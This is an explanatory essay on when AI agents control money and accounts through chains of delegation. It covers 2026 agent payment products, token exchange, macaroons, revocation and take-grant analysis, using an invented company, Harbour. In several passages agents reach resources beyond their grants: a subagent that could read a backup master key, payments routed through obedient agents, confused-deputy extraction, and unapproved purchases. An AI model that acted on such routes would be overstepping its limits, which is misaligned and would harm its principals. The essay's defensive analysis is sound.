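# When an AI agent counts as controlling a resource through chains of delegation

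## How AI agents come to hold money, accounts and other agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, accounts or other agents. For example, a system that compares flights, signs in to an airline's site and pays for a seat is an agent, while a chatbot that only lists flights is not. In 2026 several large companies released agents that can spend their users' money and log in to their users' accounts. An agent can also start other agents and hand them part of the job. After two or three such handoffs, it can be hard to work out who controls a given account or sum of money. Lawyers, economists and computer-security researchers each have their own tests of control, which give different answers for the same chain of agents.

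Software has moved money for decades. A standing order, for example, pays the same rent on the same day every month. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation (which maintains login standards for the web), distinguishes an agent, which acts on decisions the model makes while it runs, from a conventional program, which follows rules somebody wrote beforehand. Instructions to an agent are also looser. A user might forward a long email thread with a one-line request on top, or upload a scanned invoice with a voice command, and the agent has to work out from that what the user wants and how far its own powers go. A forwarded email thread is a much vaguer record of consent than a click on a "buy" button.

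Agents vary in how much they do unaided. In March 2026 the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum ranked agents on five levels, which Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* summarises. The lowest is a tool that only reacts. Above it, an "assistant" plans a few steps and leaves the execution to the user, and an "operator" runs a whole bounded task once somebody authorises it. Agents at the top two levels start and coordinate work with little human approval. The regulators thought those two levels largely theoretical. That view looked a bit dated by September, when OpenAI launched agents called dots. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that a dot with no task looks for ways to help, although its connections to the owner's apps are read-only while it does so.

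### Logins, wallets and chains

People give agents power mostly through credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that a system accepts as proof that the holder may act. A credential works for anyone who presents it, including an agent or a thief.

An AI agent can act inside an account without seeing the password. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes how its Gemini model can carry out tasks in a user's Chrome browser. The user can let Gemini sign in to particular sites using Google's Password Manager, which doesn't share the passwords with Gemini, and can revoke that permission for any site at any time. Gemini can also access sites where the user is already signed in.

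Each dot has its own cloud computer, which its owner can open to see what the agent is doing, and can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins. Riley reports that any action that could affect the user's accounts must first pass a check that OpenAI calls auto-review. OpenAI's monitoring system can also halt a dot, temporarily or permanently, over a safety concern. OpenAI has also previewed specialist agents that an employer sets up for one defined job, such as procurement or invoice processing, with their own identity and credentials instead of a person's login. South objects to borrowed logins because they make the agent look exactly like the user, and argues that an agent should be able to prove whom it acts for while remaining recognisable as an agent.

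In November OpenAI gave dots a way to pay. Constantin (2026) describes the process in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what the user allowed. The card network then issues a payment token that stands in for the card and has its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls this the first wallet to combine hidden card details with a security check on every purchase. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely and set limits on spending, categories or time periods instead of approving each purchase.

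Some AI agents already pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose issuers aim to keep their value level with an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. A public ledger records who has how many tokens, and software called a wallet manages the secret keys needed to move them. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, offers wallets that an agent operates by typed commands within a policy set by the user. The policy sets a daily or monthly limit and lists approved and blocked recipients. The key exists as two shares, and a transfer needs both. The agent never sees either share, and Circle cannot move the funds without the user's involvement.

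Other companies limit agents in different ways. At the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, a customer can connect an agent to the main account or confine it to a separate portfolio, where it cannot see the customer's other holdings. The company compared this to handing over a gift card instead of a bank account, but at launch customers could not yet set a maximum trade size. By November 2026 they could set trading limits and choose which products the agent may use (Bulusu, 2026, *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading*). The internet company Cloudflare has announced a design with two layers. Papper, in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, describes an Account Wallet for the human owner, who can create "Virtual Wallets" for agents, each with its own key and a spending cap. Papper reasons that an owner can worry less about an agent with $10 than about one with $1,000. At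 the time of the announcement, customers could only claim a username.

Cloudflare's two layers form a short delegation chain, which is a series of grants that passes a person's power over a resource to an agent and then to further agents. The person or company on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. A subagent is an AI agent that another AI agent starts or instructs. Engineers now routinely split work among agents. For example, the insurer Allianz uses seven specialised agents to process claims for spoiled food, according to Digital Watch. South still counts subagents as a separate risk, because the chains they form have no clear mechanism for narrowing the power at each step.

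The chain also includes the provider, the company that supplies and runs an agent, and the deployer, the company that puts it to use. These are often different firms, so a company can run the machine an agent works on without having any stake in the money the agent spends.

### Five things that "control" can mean

An AI agent can control a resource in one sense but not in another, and using the word "control" for every sense causes a good deal of confusion. Nobody needs to separate these senses for a person with cash in a pocket, because they all apply at once.

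In the plainest sense, an agent controls a resource if it can use it now, such as by moving the money or operating the account, regardless of what anyone intended. Google lists completing a purchase without the user's permission among the mistakes Gemini might make, and as long as that can happen, Gemini is able to buy things.

An agent is allowed to use a resource when somebody entitled to allow it has done so. This is easy to confuse with having a permission, which is what engineers call an action that the access rules directly let an agent take. Permissions are often much broader than what the principal had in mind. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of an agent that plans a family holiday on a budget of $5,000. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts a counteroffer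 from the airline's agent that quietly drops the checked bags. The payment system had authorisation for every payment, so in one sense the family allowed the purchases, but in another sense it clearly did not. Wagman's complaint is that payment systems can verify only the spending authority.

An agent may also need permission from more than one party. A user can tell an agent to shop on Amazon, but Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets.

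Another power is the ability to take the resource back. For keys and logins, this means revoking a grant so that the agent, and those it passed the grant to, can no longer use it. A Chrome user can revoke Gemini's grant for a site by deleting that site from Gemini's sign-in list. A provider can have a related power without owning anything in the account, as OpenAI does when its monitoring system pauses a dot. Revoking a key prevents further payments but doesn't reverse those already made. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet keep the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item. A stablecoin payment normally has no such protection, so the sender has to rely on the recipient to return the money.

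Control can also mean receiving the goods, profit or interest that a resource brings. Usually the principal receives them. Wagman points out that the beneficiary could change without any change in who holds which key. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, but if an agent's platform earned fees or advertising money from merchants, the agent's choices might start to serve the platform's interests, even though the platform cannot spend from the user's account.

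The last of these is answering for the resource, which means having to explain or pay when something goes wrong. Google tells users that they are responsible for Gemini's actions during a task, including unexpected purchases. So if Gemini buys something nobody asked for, it was able to make the purchase and the user had not allowed it, but under Google's terms the user answers for it. The British regulators likewise will not accept "my agent did it" as a defence from companies. They also acknowledge what they call the problem of many hands, where the maker of the model, the firm that built a system around it and the firm that deployed the system each contributed to the harm. Who should pay in such cases is a separate dispute.

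### The agent's control and a person's control through it

"Who controls this wallet?" combines two questions, whether the AI agent itself controls the wallet and which person or company controls it through the agent. Control can exist at both levels at once, so an agent's control of the money doesn't rule out a human's. For example, a treasurer who decides on every payment controls the company's account, and the company controls it through the treasurer.

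AI agents give a further reason to keep the questions apart, because the five meanings don't all fit software equally well. An agent can spend money and have permissions, and it could have the power to cancel a subagent's key. It is harder to say that an agent benefits, because whatever it buys normally goes to somebody else. At present an agent can't answer for the money. Digital Watch observes that under both the British approach and the European Union's AI Act, deploying an agent does not transfer legal accountability to it. Even if an agent had all the practical power over a wallet, a court would still have to find a person or company behind it.

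The owner of a Circle wallet may be asleep while an agent trades all night without anyone's approval, but the owner set the limits and still has custody of the funds. The agent's independence therefore doesn't show that the owner has given up control. A company's responsibility for an agent also doesn't show that the company controlled it, since the company may have had no practical way to stop it.

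OpenAI expects to change how ChatGPT Wallet divides control between the user and the agent. While the user approves each purchase, the user has a lot of control and the agent has little. If a monthly limit replaces the approvals, the agent can choose what to buy and the user no longer decides on each item, though the user could keep the same power to shut the whole thing off. Wagman expects the approvals to go and thinks they should, because an agent that needs them every time is only a faster checkout button.

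### The Harbour case

Tests of control are easier to compare on a single set of facts, so we use one invented case here. Harbour Ltd, whose director is Ines, has a wallet holding $100,000 in stablecoins. Harbour's AI agent, O, runs on the servers of a provider, P, and has started two subagents, S1 and S2. S1 has paid $800 in advance to X, an agent that another firm, Quay, deployed. Each of them has the following to work with.

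| Party | What it holds or can use |
|---|---|
| Ines | The master key to Harbour's wallet, and the power to cancel any other key |
| O | A key that can spend $5,000 a day |
| P | The servers on which O runs |
| S1 | A key limited to $1,000 |
| S2 | No wallet key, but a cloud login that can read the store where a backup of the master key lies |
| X | The only key to its own wallet, which X generated itself |
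| Quay | No sight of X's key: nobody at the firm has seen it |

Most of this has a counterpart in 2026 products. O's daily allowance is the sort of rule Circle lets its customers set, and S1's smaller key resembles one of Cloudflare's capped wallets. X's wallet is the opposite of Circle's design, in which the agent never sees the key, because only X has the key to it.

S2 is the unusual case because nobody gave it any power to pay. Its login would let it open the backup, but the facts don't establish that it ever has.

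The $100,000 and the $800 each raise two questions: whether an AI agent controls the money, and which person or company controls it through an agent. Ines has the master key to the wallet holding the $100,000 and can revoke everyone else's keys, but the wallet belongs to Harbour, and she has the key as its director. O, which runs on P's machines, could move the entire sum in twenty days if nobody intervened, and S2 would need to open only one file to get the master key. S1 sent the $800 to X, and only X can spend it. Quay put X to work but cannot open X's wallet, so it is not obvious that any person or company controls the $800 through an agent.

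## Access permissions passed from agent to agent

Under the simplest technical test of control, an agent controls a resource to the extent that the system guarding it will accept the agent's credentials for an action. O controls some of Harbour's money because the wallet carries out any payment O signs with its key, up to $5,000 a day. It does not matter under this test what Ines wanted O to buy or who owns the money.

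*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) described the access controls of early shared computers with a few abstract models. The best known is the access matrix, a table with a row for each party that can act and a column for each object, such as a file or a wallet. The cell where a row and a column meet lists what that party may do to that object. If M is the table, agent a controls resource r for action p exactly when p is in the cell M[a, r]. Strictly speaking, a row belongs to a set of rights and not to a program, so a program can move between rows. For example, an agent that logs in with Ines's password moves into her row.

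Few systems store the whole table. Some keep each column next to its object, as a list of who may do what. Others give each party its own row as a set of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and permits its use, so holding one is enough to prove the right to use that resource. An operating system can make capabilities unforgeable by stopping programs from altering them, while tokens sent over the internet rely on cryptography. The choice matters once agents start other agents. If Harbour's wallet worked from a list, somebody would have to add S1 to it before S1 could pay anyone. With capabilities, O can pass one to S1 directly.

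### One request, step by step

Many online services give programs access through OAuth, a standard under which a program receives a token with limited powers instead of the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another. Suppose Harbour keeps its invoices with an online accounting service, and O needs S1 to find out what Harbour owes Quay.

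1. Ines signs in to the authorization server, which issues tokens for the accounting service, and agrees that O may read and edit Harbour's invoices.
2. The server issues O a signed token that covers both actions and expires after a set time.
3. S1 only needs to read. O sends the server its own token along with a token that identifies S1, and asks for a new token that permits reading alone.
4. The server checks both tokens and issues the new one. O passes it to S1, and S1 presents it to the accounting service.
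5. The accounting service checks the signature, the expiry time, the intended recipient and whether the token covers reading invoices. If everything is in order, it returns the invoices.

Leaving out the expiry time and a few other fields, S1's token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "ines@harbour.example",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "S1",
    "act": { "sub": "O" }
  }
}
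```

The "sub" field at the top identifies the subject, the person on whose behalf the request is made. The outer "act" field identifies the current actor, S1. The "act" field nested inside it identifies an earlier actor, O. A longer chain would have more nested "act" fields, with the earliest actor in the deepest one.

Under the standard, the accounting service may base its decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. The token lists earlier actors only as a record of its history. So if the accounting service had barred O last week, S1's token would still work today.

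The delegation history can be incomplete because the authorization server decides whether to record an actor. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain. It proposes six sets of rules to choose from. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), a proposal for a new agent identity protocol, overstates the problem when it says that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, since the nested fields exist to hold that record. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that different types of token lack a consistent way to represent these relationships.

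A developer named Binula wrote to the OAuth mailing list about a program that exchanged its token and then exchanged the resulting token. The program's identifier appeared twice in the delegation chain, and RFC 8693 doesn't specify whether to keep or merge the duplicates. An auditor who counted the layers would mistake one actor for two.

### Delegation and impersonation

S1's token is an example of delegation because it identifies both the user and the agent. In impersonation, the token identifies only the user, so a service that receives it can't distinguish the agent from her. Which type the server issues can depend on how a program fills in the exchange request. If O sent Ines's token without a token for the actor, the server could issue only an impersonation token. S1 would then act with the permissions in Ines's row of the matrix, and the accounting service's log would show that Ines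 had read the invoices.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that an outside party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the action. The paper proposes a credential that combines the agent's identity and properties, its permissions, information about the user, and a cryptographic signature that ties them together.

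The agent's properties matter for more than record-keeping. South and colleagues give the example of an agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it the whole patient record, including a video assessment, but the agent can only process text. It produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the agent had been identified to the portal as text-only, the portal could have flagged the case for human review.

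### Making each grant narrower

A chain of grants that starts with a user is safer if no agent can pass on more access than it received. With token exchange, the authorization server has to enforce this rule, and every handoff requires a message to the server. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, let an agent narrow a token's permissions without contacting anyone.

They do this with HMAC, a function that combines a key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can work back from the code to the key. For S1's request, the chain could run as follows:

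```
sig0 = HMAC(secret, "request 123")
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "invoices only")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "read only")
```

O receives the first two pieces of text and sig1. It adds "read only", computes sig2, and gives S1 all the text along with sig2, but not sig1. S1 could add another restriction in the same way, but it can't remove "read only" because it would need sig1, which it can't compute from sig2. When S1 uses the token, the issuer recomputes the chain from the secret and the text and checks that the result matches the token's code.

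*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) describes a system for agents built on this design. Each agent must add its identifier and list the permissions it is passing on, and the final permissions are those that appear on every list. If a faulty agent omits a permission, the result is a refusal rather than excess access. Before a service acts, a central server also checks that the user and every agent in the chain may perform the action. This check is the opposite of the rule in RFC 8693, and under it a ban on O would also stop S1.

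The system chooses the initial permissions by matching the user's request against descriptions of the available tools, and grants ten at most. Veski and colleagues tested this on two collections, with 1,217 and 3,176 tools. The system found everything the task needed in 90.9% and 92.3% of requests, but about three quarters of the permissions it granted were unnecessary. On the smaller collection, lowering the maximum to three cut the unnecessary share to 40.2%, but the system then missed something essential in about a third of requests. Narrowing guarantees that S1 can't have more permissions than O had, but O may have started with far more than the task needed.

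The macaroon design is faster than token exchange, but the difference doesn't matter much yet. In simulated chains of up to 25 handoffs, with a fixed delay of 20 milliseconds per network hop, it roughly halved the delay. In ten runs of a working prototype, a full request took 10.8 seconds on average, and the language models accounted for about ten of those seconds.

Macaroons are less suitable when several companies need to check the same token, because checking one requires the secret, and anyone with the secret can forge a token. In Prakash's protocol, each agent instead signs its own block of restrictions with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In the worked example, a user's system allows the first agent to search and send email for 30 minutes with a budget of $5. That agent passes on only the permission to search, with a budget of $1, and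 has to state why. The search service checks both signatures and the limits before it responds.

Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and the protocol blocked all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens blocked four of the six kinds. They didn't stop an agent from exceeding a maximum chain length or leaving the reason for a handoff blank, but they have no rules about either, so these two results mostly show that the new protocol has more rules.

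The narrowing rule does not by itself limit total spending. The amount in one of these tokens is a ceiling for that token, not a running balance, so Prakash leaves it to the software running the agents to add up what they spend. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent with permission to buy one item. It sends out two subagents with the same permission, and each buys an item. Neither subagent exceeded its grant, and neither grant was wider than the original. If O started six subagents with $1,000 each, they could likewise spend $6,000 in a day unless the wallet counted their payments against O's allowance.

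Zhou and Zhang describe a remedy in which agents share a record, and each agent reserves part of the limit there before spending it. An agent must check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, or two agents could reserve the same dollar. With such a record, a $1,000 key might give its holder control of much less than $1,000, depending on what the other agents have already spent.

### Payment mandates and credential keepers

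A payment mandate is a signed record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. Google announced a system of mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. In that version, a user who is present signs for the exact basket of goods, while a user who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as a price limit, and the agent shops within them. A merchant or bank can then check the user's signature instead of relying on the agent's account of what the user wanted.

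In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter design by their company, ChainIT. A record of the grant lists whom the agent may pay and for what purposes, the limits on each payment and on the total, and whether the agent may pass its authority on. This record alone can't be used to make a payment. For each payment, the system computes a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the payee, the amount or another material detail. It then reserves the money against the budget and issues a credential that works once, for that digest only. If Harbour had used this design, S1 could not have used its credential for the $800 payment to pay anyone other than X or to pay X a different amount.

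A payment outside the agent's limits, such as one to a new payee, needs biometric approval from an authorized person. Blackburn and colleagues provide a specification and a worked scenario but no test results. Even a perfect mandate would not settle who bears the loss when a purchase goes wrong.

In ChainIT's design, the agent never gets the keys to the payment account. Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems that also keep credentials away from agents. In MiniScope, an agent sends its requests through an intermediary and never receives a reusable credential. In SUDP, the user approves a standard description of an operation, and a custodian holding the credentials carries out only the operation that matches that description. Circle's wallets and Google's password manager similarly let an agent act without seeing the credentials.

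These designs complicate the credential test slightly, because an agent without a key can still cause a payment if a custodian will carry out its request. The test therefore has to count permission to make the request as well as possession of a key. The custodian also has some control, because it can refuse.

### Taking a grant back

Redell's 1970s thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, identified a conflict between passing capabilities freely and revoking them later. The conflict persists in token exchange. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one. If Ines revokes O's token, S1's token may keep working until it expires, unless the system is set up to pass revocations on.

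Veski and colleagues' system can stop a request at once by cancelling its identification number, because every service must check with the central server before acting. Prakash relies mainly on tokens that expire within an hour. These don't need a central check, but an agent that can spend money every second could spend a lot before its token expires.

It is less obvious what should happen when an agent has two independent grants. Suppose O and a second Harbour agent, a bookkeeper, have each given S1 access to the invoices, and Ines withdraws only O's grant to S1. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out the answer for systems in which any one valid grant is enough. They represent the grants as arrows in a graph G, which starts from one or more "roots", parties whose authority everyone accepts. Withdrawing a grant e should remove access from this set of agents:

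T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents reachable from a root along the arrows, and the backslash means "except those in". An agent belongs to T(e) exactly when every path to it from a root uses e. Removing e breaks all of those paths, whereas any path that avoided e would still connect the agent to a root. S1 therefore keeps its access through the bookkeeper.

If Ines withdraws both grants to S1 at the same time, software that evaluates each withdrawal separately will wrongly leave S1 with access, because each calculation still includes the other grant. The software has to remove both grants from the graph before checking who remains connected. In about 21% of the 39,991 sets of withdrawals that Liu and colleagues sampled on random graphs, evaluating the withdrawals one at a time left some agents with access they should have lost.

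Another test of the rule replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single grant, drawn from 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. The obvious method, cutting off the agent that received the grant and everything below it, was right in only 35.7% of cases. It wrongly cut off a shared agent in all 320 cases where that agent had another valid grant. A method that followed the chain only inside one company was right in 49% of cases, and it missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have affected another company.

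Liu and colleagues designed the workflows themselves, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often real companies will run into the problem. Predictably, a search confined to one company misses agents elsewhere. Their method calculates which agents should lose access once the withdrawal is known, but somebody still has to tell the other companies, and the agents can keep working in the meantime.

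The outcome of a payment can be uncertain even if the grant is revoked promptly. Zhou and Zhang consider a request that times out before the service confirms it. Revoking the grant blocks a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first went through.

### The verdict on Harbour's agents

Applied to the Harbour case, the test gives each agent the following direct permissions.

| Agent | Harbour's wallet | Store with the backup key | X's wallet |
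|---|---|---|---|
| O | Pay up to $5,000 a day | None | None |
| S1 | Pay up to $1,000 | None | None |
| S2 | None | Read | None |
| X | None | None | Pay any amount |

O controls $5,000 of Harbour's $100,000 on any given day. S1 controls at most $1,000, or $200 if the wallet counts the $800 it has already paid. Ines also controls this money, because her master key covers the whole wallet and she can cancel the agents' keys. At least for this wallet, the test answers both questions sensibly. The agents have limited control, and Harbour has control through them by way of its director.

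S2 doesn't control any of the money under this test. It can read the store that contains the backup of the master key, but the test counts only direct permissions, not what S2 could do after opening the file. P has no control either, even though O uses its key on P's machines.

X has sole and complete control over the $800 in its wallet. The test can't identify a person or company that controls the money through X. X generated the key itself, so there is no grant to trace back to Quay, and Quay has no credential of its own for the wallet.

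### Where credentials mislead

The test works best when every party has its own credential. If O borrowed Ines's login, the wallet's records couldn't show which of them had made a payment. Agents that click and type on a screen, as a person would, pose a similar problem. South warns that they bypass the access controls on services' programming interfaces.

Some services don't require a credential. Prakash cites a scan by the security firm Knostic of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. None of them had authentication. Under the credential test, anyone who can connect to such a server controls its tools, which is true but doesn't much narrow down who has control.

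A credential can also omit part of what the user specified. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service can check that credential correctly and still let the agent write to Bob. The test correctly finds that the agent can send mail to anyone, but it can't recover the user's narrower instruction from the credential.

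Records also often stop at a company's boundary. South finds that OAuth works well for agents within one organisation's systems but may not be enough when agents cross into another organisation's systems. Harbour can trace its own keys as far as the $800 payment. If X then gave a copy of its key to a subagent, Harbour would have no record of it, and Quay might not either. The public ledger would show money leaving X's wallet, but not which of the two agents had signed the payment.

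## What an agent can reach beyond its own permissions

An agent's reach is everything it can bring about, directly or through other agents and programs. S2 can reach Harbour's money through a backup file, so a list of S2's direct permissions doesn't include this route.

*Robust Composition* (Miller 2006), a dissertation on making programs work together when they might harm each other, distinguishes "permission", what a program may do directly, from "authority", what it can bring about directly or through other programs. Lawyers use "authority" for something else, so "reach" is less confusing. Miller's example has two programs, Alice and Bob, and a file of passwords. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob does not, but has permission to send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever Bob asks for, Bob can change the file. A complete table of permissions would show that Bob can talk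 to Alice and that Alice can write to the file, but not that Alice does what Bob asks.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, describes a permissions failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, collected statistics about its use. To let it save them, staff gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also contained the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission to write there and allowed it, so the compiler overwrote the records.

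The user had reached the billing file through the compiler. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had permissions from two sources, its user and its own home directory, and no way to specify which to use for a given file access. Blocking certain file names wouldn't have solved the problem, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write there. Hardy's colleagues added a way for the compiler to switch between its two sets of permissions, but some applications soon needed more than two.

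Hardy preferred capabilities. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use it to write the output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, later gave the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks.

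An agent that handles other people's requests is in much the same position as the compiler. If O pays any invoice that looks genuine, X can get money out of Harbour's wallet without a key. Rashidi's survey of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), describes SEAgent, a system that tracks agents' interactions in a graph and treats agents gaining extra power through other agents as a confused-deputy problem.

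Programs often have more access than a task requires because of how they receive their instructions. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp` receives the names of two files and opens them itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. With `cat`, the user's command shell can open the two files and pass on only those, so `cat` needs no other access, although today it still runs with all of the user's. An agent that works under its user's login is like `cp` because it can open every file the user can, even if its task involves only two.

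### The take-grant model

Working out an agent's reach means following permissions through several agents and files. The take-grant model does this with a graph. Each point is either a subject, which can act, or an object, such as a file, which can't. An arrow from one point to another carries the rights that the first has over the second. Two of the possible rights, "take" and "grant", allow other rights to spread. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out four rules:

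- **Take:** if A can take from B, and B has a right over C, then A can acquire that right over C.
- **Grant:** if A can grant to B, and A has a right over C, then A can give B that right over C.
- **Create:** A can create a new point and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** A can give up rights it has over another point.

In each rule, A must be a subject. B can be a file, so a file can hold a right that an agent later takes from it.

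The main question is whether A could ever acquire a particular right over C. If every point that can hold a right is a subject, the answer is yes whenever some subject has the right and a path of take and grant arrows connects that subject to A. The direction of the arrows makes no difference, because cooperating agents can get round it. Suppose A can take from B, but B can't take from A, and B wants a key that A holds:

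1. B creates a folder and has take and grant rights over it.
2. A takes the grant right over the folder from B.
3. A uses that right to put the key in the folder.
4. B takes the key from the folder.

Direction does matter when a path runs through a passive object. A key can pass from A to B through a shared folder if A can grant to the folder and B can take from it, but no key can pass between them through the folder if both can only take from it.

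Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, showed that a computer can answer this kind of question in time proportional to the number of points and arrows in the graph. Listing every right that anyone could ever acquire is slower. Frank and Bishop (1996), in *Extending The Take-Grant Protection System*, give a method whose running time can grow with the fourth power of the number of points, so doubling the points could mean sixteen times the work.

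All this assumes that everyone cooperates, including the people who already have the right. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) defines a narrower case, theft, in which nobody who had the right at the start grants it to anyone. The definition still allows an owner to help in other ways, because someone could trick the owner into it. Theft can also be tested for in linear time.

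### Harbour as a graph

In the Harbour case, the important right is the master key's power to pay any amount. Suppose the agents can also exchange messages along the chain, and that S1 can write to X because the two have done business. These arrows could then spread the right:

| From | To | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Backup store | Harbour's wallet | Pay any amount |
| S2 | Backup store | Take |
| S2 | O | Grant |
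| O | S1 | Grant |
| S1 | X | Grant |

The grant arrows represent messages, since a message can contain a key. S2's login only lets it read the store. Reading a file normally gives an agent information, not rights, but a secret key works for anyone who knows it, so reading the key amounts to taking the right. Miller compares such secrets to the popular idea of a Swiss bank account number.

The graph leaves out Ines. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, advise removing people who could pass on a right but whom the owner trusts not to. If Ines were included, the analysis would always find that O could get the master key, because she could give it to O whenever she liked.

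S2 can gain the power to pay out all $100,000 in one step, by taking the right from the store. It can then grant the right to O. If S2 obeys O, O doesn't need the master key, because it can tell S2 to make the payment. Like Bob, O would then be moving money through another program without acquiring any new right.

P had no control under the credential test, but it has reach through O. Miller observes that a misbehaving host can misuse any access belonging to the programs it runs. P runs O, so unless a safeguard hides O's key from P, P can spend $5,000 a day. It can also reach the rest if S2 obeys O.

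If Ines cancels S2's access to the backup store before S2 opens the file, S2, O, S1, X and P all lose their route to the $100,000, because every route to the master key in this graph starts with that access. The agents could still share O's allowance of $5,000 a day.

Cancelling O's wallet key instead would still leave O able to reach the $100,000 through S2. Removing the arrow from S2 to O would stop S2 from sending O the master key, but S2 could still make payments on O's orders. If S2 has already copied the master key, cancelling S2's access to the store is too late, and Ines has to replace the key.

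Only X has the key to the wallet holding the $800, but Quay may also control that money. If X pays whomever Quay tells it to pay, Quay controls the $800 through X without needing the key. We don't know whether X would obey.

### When nobody can compute an agent's reach

The Harbour graph is small, and the take-grant model has only four rules. Real systems have their own rules for passing on access. Harrison and colleagues studied a general model in which the designer of a system writes the rules. Each rule can check whether certain rights are in certain cells of the access matrix. If they are, the rule adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a given right can ever appear in a cell that didn't contain it before.

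No algorithm can predict whether an arbitrary access system will leak a right, because an access system can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject "owns" the next one, which keeps the squares in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its square. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Every move of the machine becomes a rule that changes these rights, and when the machine needs more tape, a rule creates another subject. The system leaks the right only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict whether an arbitrary machine will do that.

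Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm for systems in which each rule makes a single change, but they considered such systems unrealistic. The question can also be answered if no rule can create anything new, though it then belongs to a class of problems that probably take exponential time to solve. A cap on the number of subagents would therefore make the question answerable in principle, but perhaps not in practice.

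The result shows that designers can write rules for which no general method of calculation exists, and Miller calls writing such rules "depressingly easy". He complains that people often misread the result as saying that the calculation is never possible. Designers can also choose rules like take and grant, for which the calculation is quick. Harrison and colleagues point out that somebody might still prove a particular system safe.

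If there are only a few fixed rules for passing on access, a program can check what access each agent could acquire. If agents can set up new services with their own rules for granting access, there may be no general way to check this. Anyone who will need to compute an agent's reach should therefore settle the rules before the agents start work.

A cautious estimate may still be possible. Miller uses EA for the access an agent will eventually have, directly or indirectly. TA is a larger set, calculated from the arrangement of permissions alone, as if every program might do its worst. BA also takes into account how some of the programs behave. The three sets are nested:

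EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". Nobody can calculate EA in general, because it depends on everything the programs will do. But anything outside TA is also outside EA, so if TA doesn't include the wallet, the agent will never reach it. If TA does include the wallet, the agent might reach it. Miller's definitions were informal, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal ones.

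### Does reach count too much?

Almost any agent can reach almost any resource if unlikely routes count. X is an outsider to Harbour, but it could get the master key if S2 copied the key, O passed the copy to S1, and S1 sent it to X. If all the agents in a company can message one another, the take-grant model allows each of them to acquire any right that another has. Every agent then has the same reach, so comparing their reach does little to help decide who controls the money.

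One way to separate likely routes from unlikely ones is to count the agents that would have to help. Snyder calls this number the conspiracy and gives a method for finding the smallest one. For either S2 or O to get the master key, only S2 has to act. For S1 to get it, both S2 and O have to act. For X to get it, S2, O and S1 all have to act.

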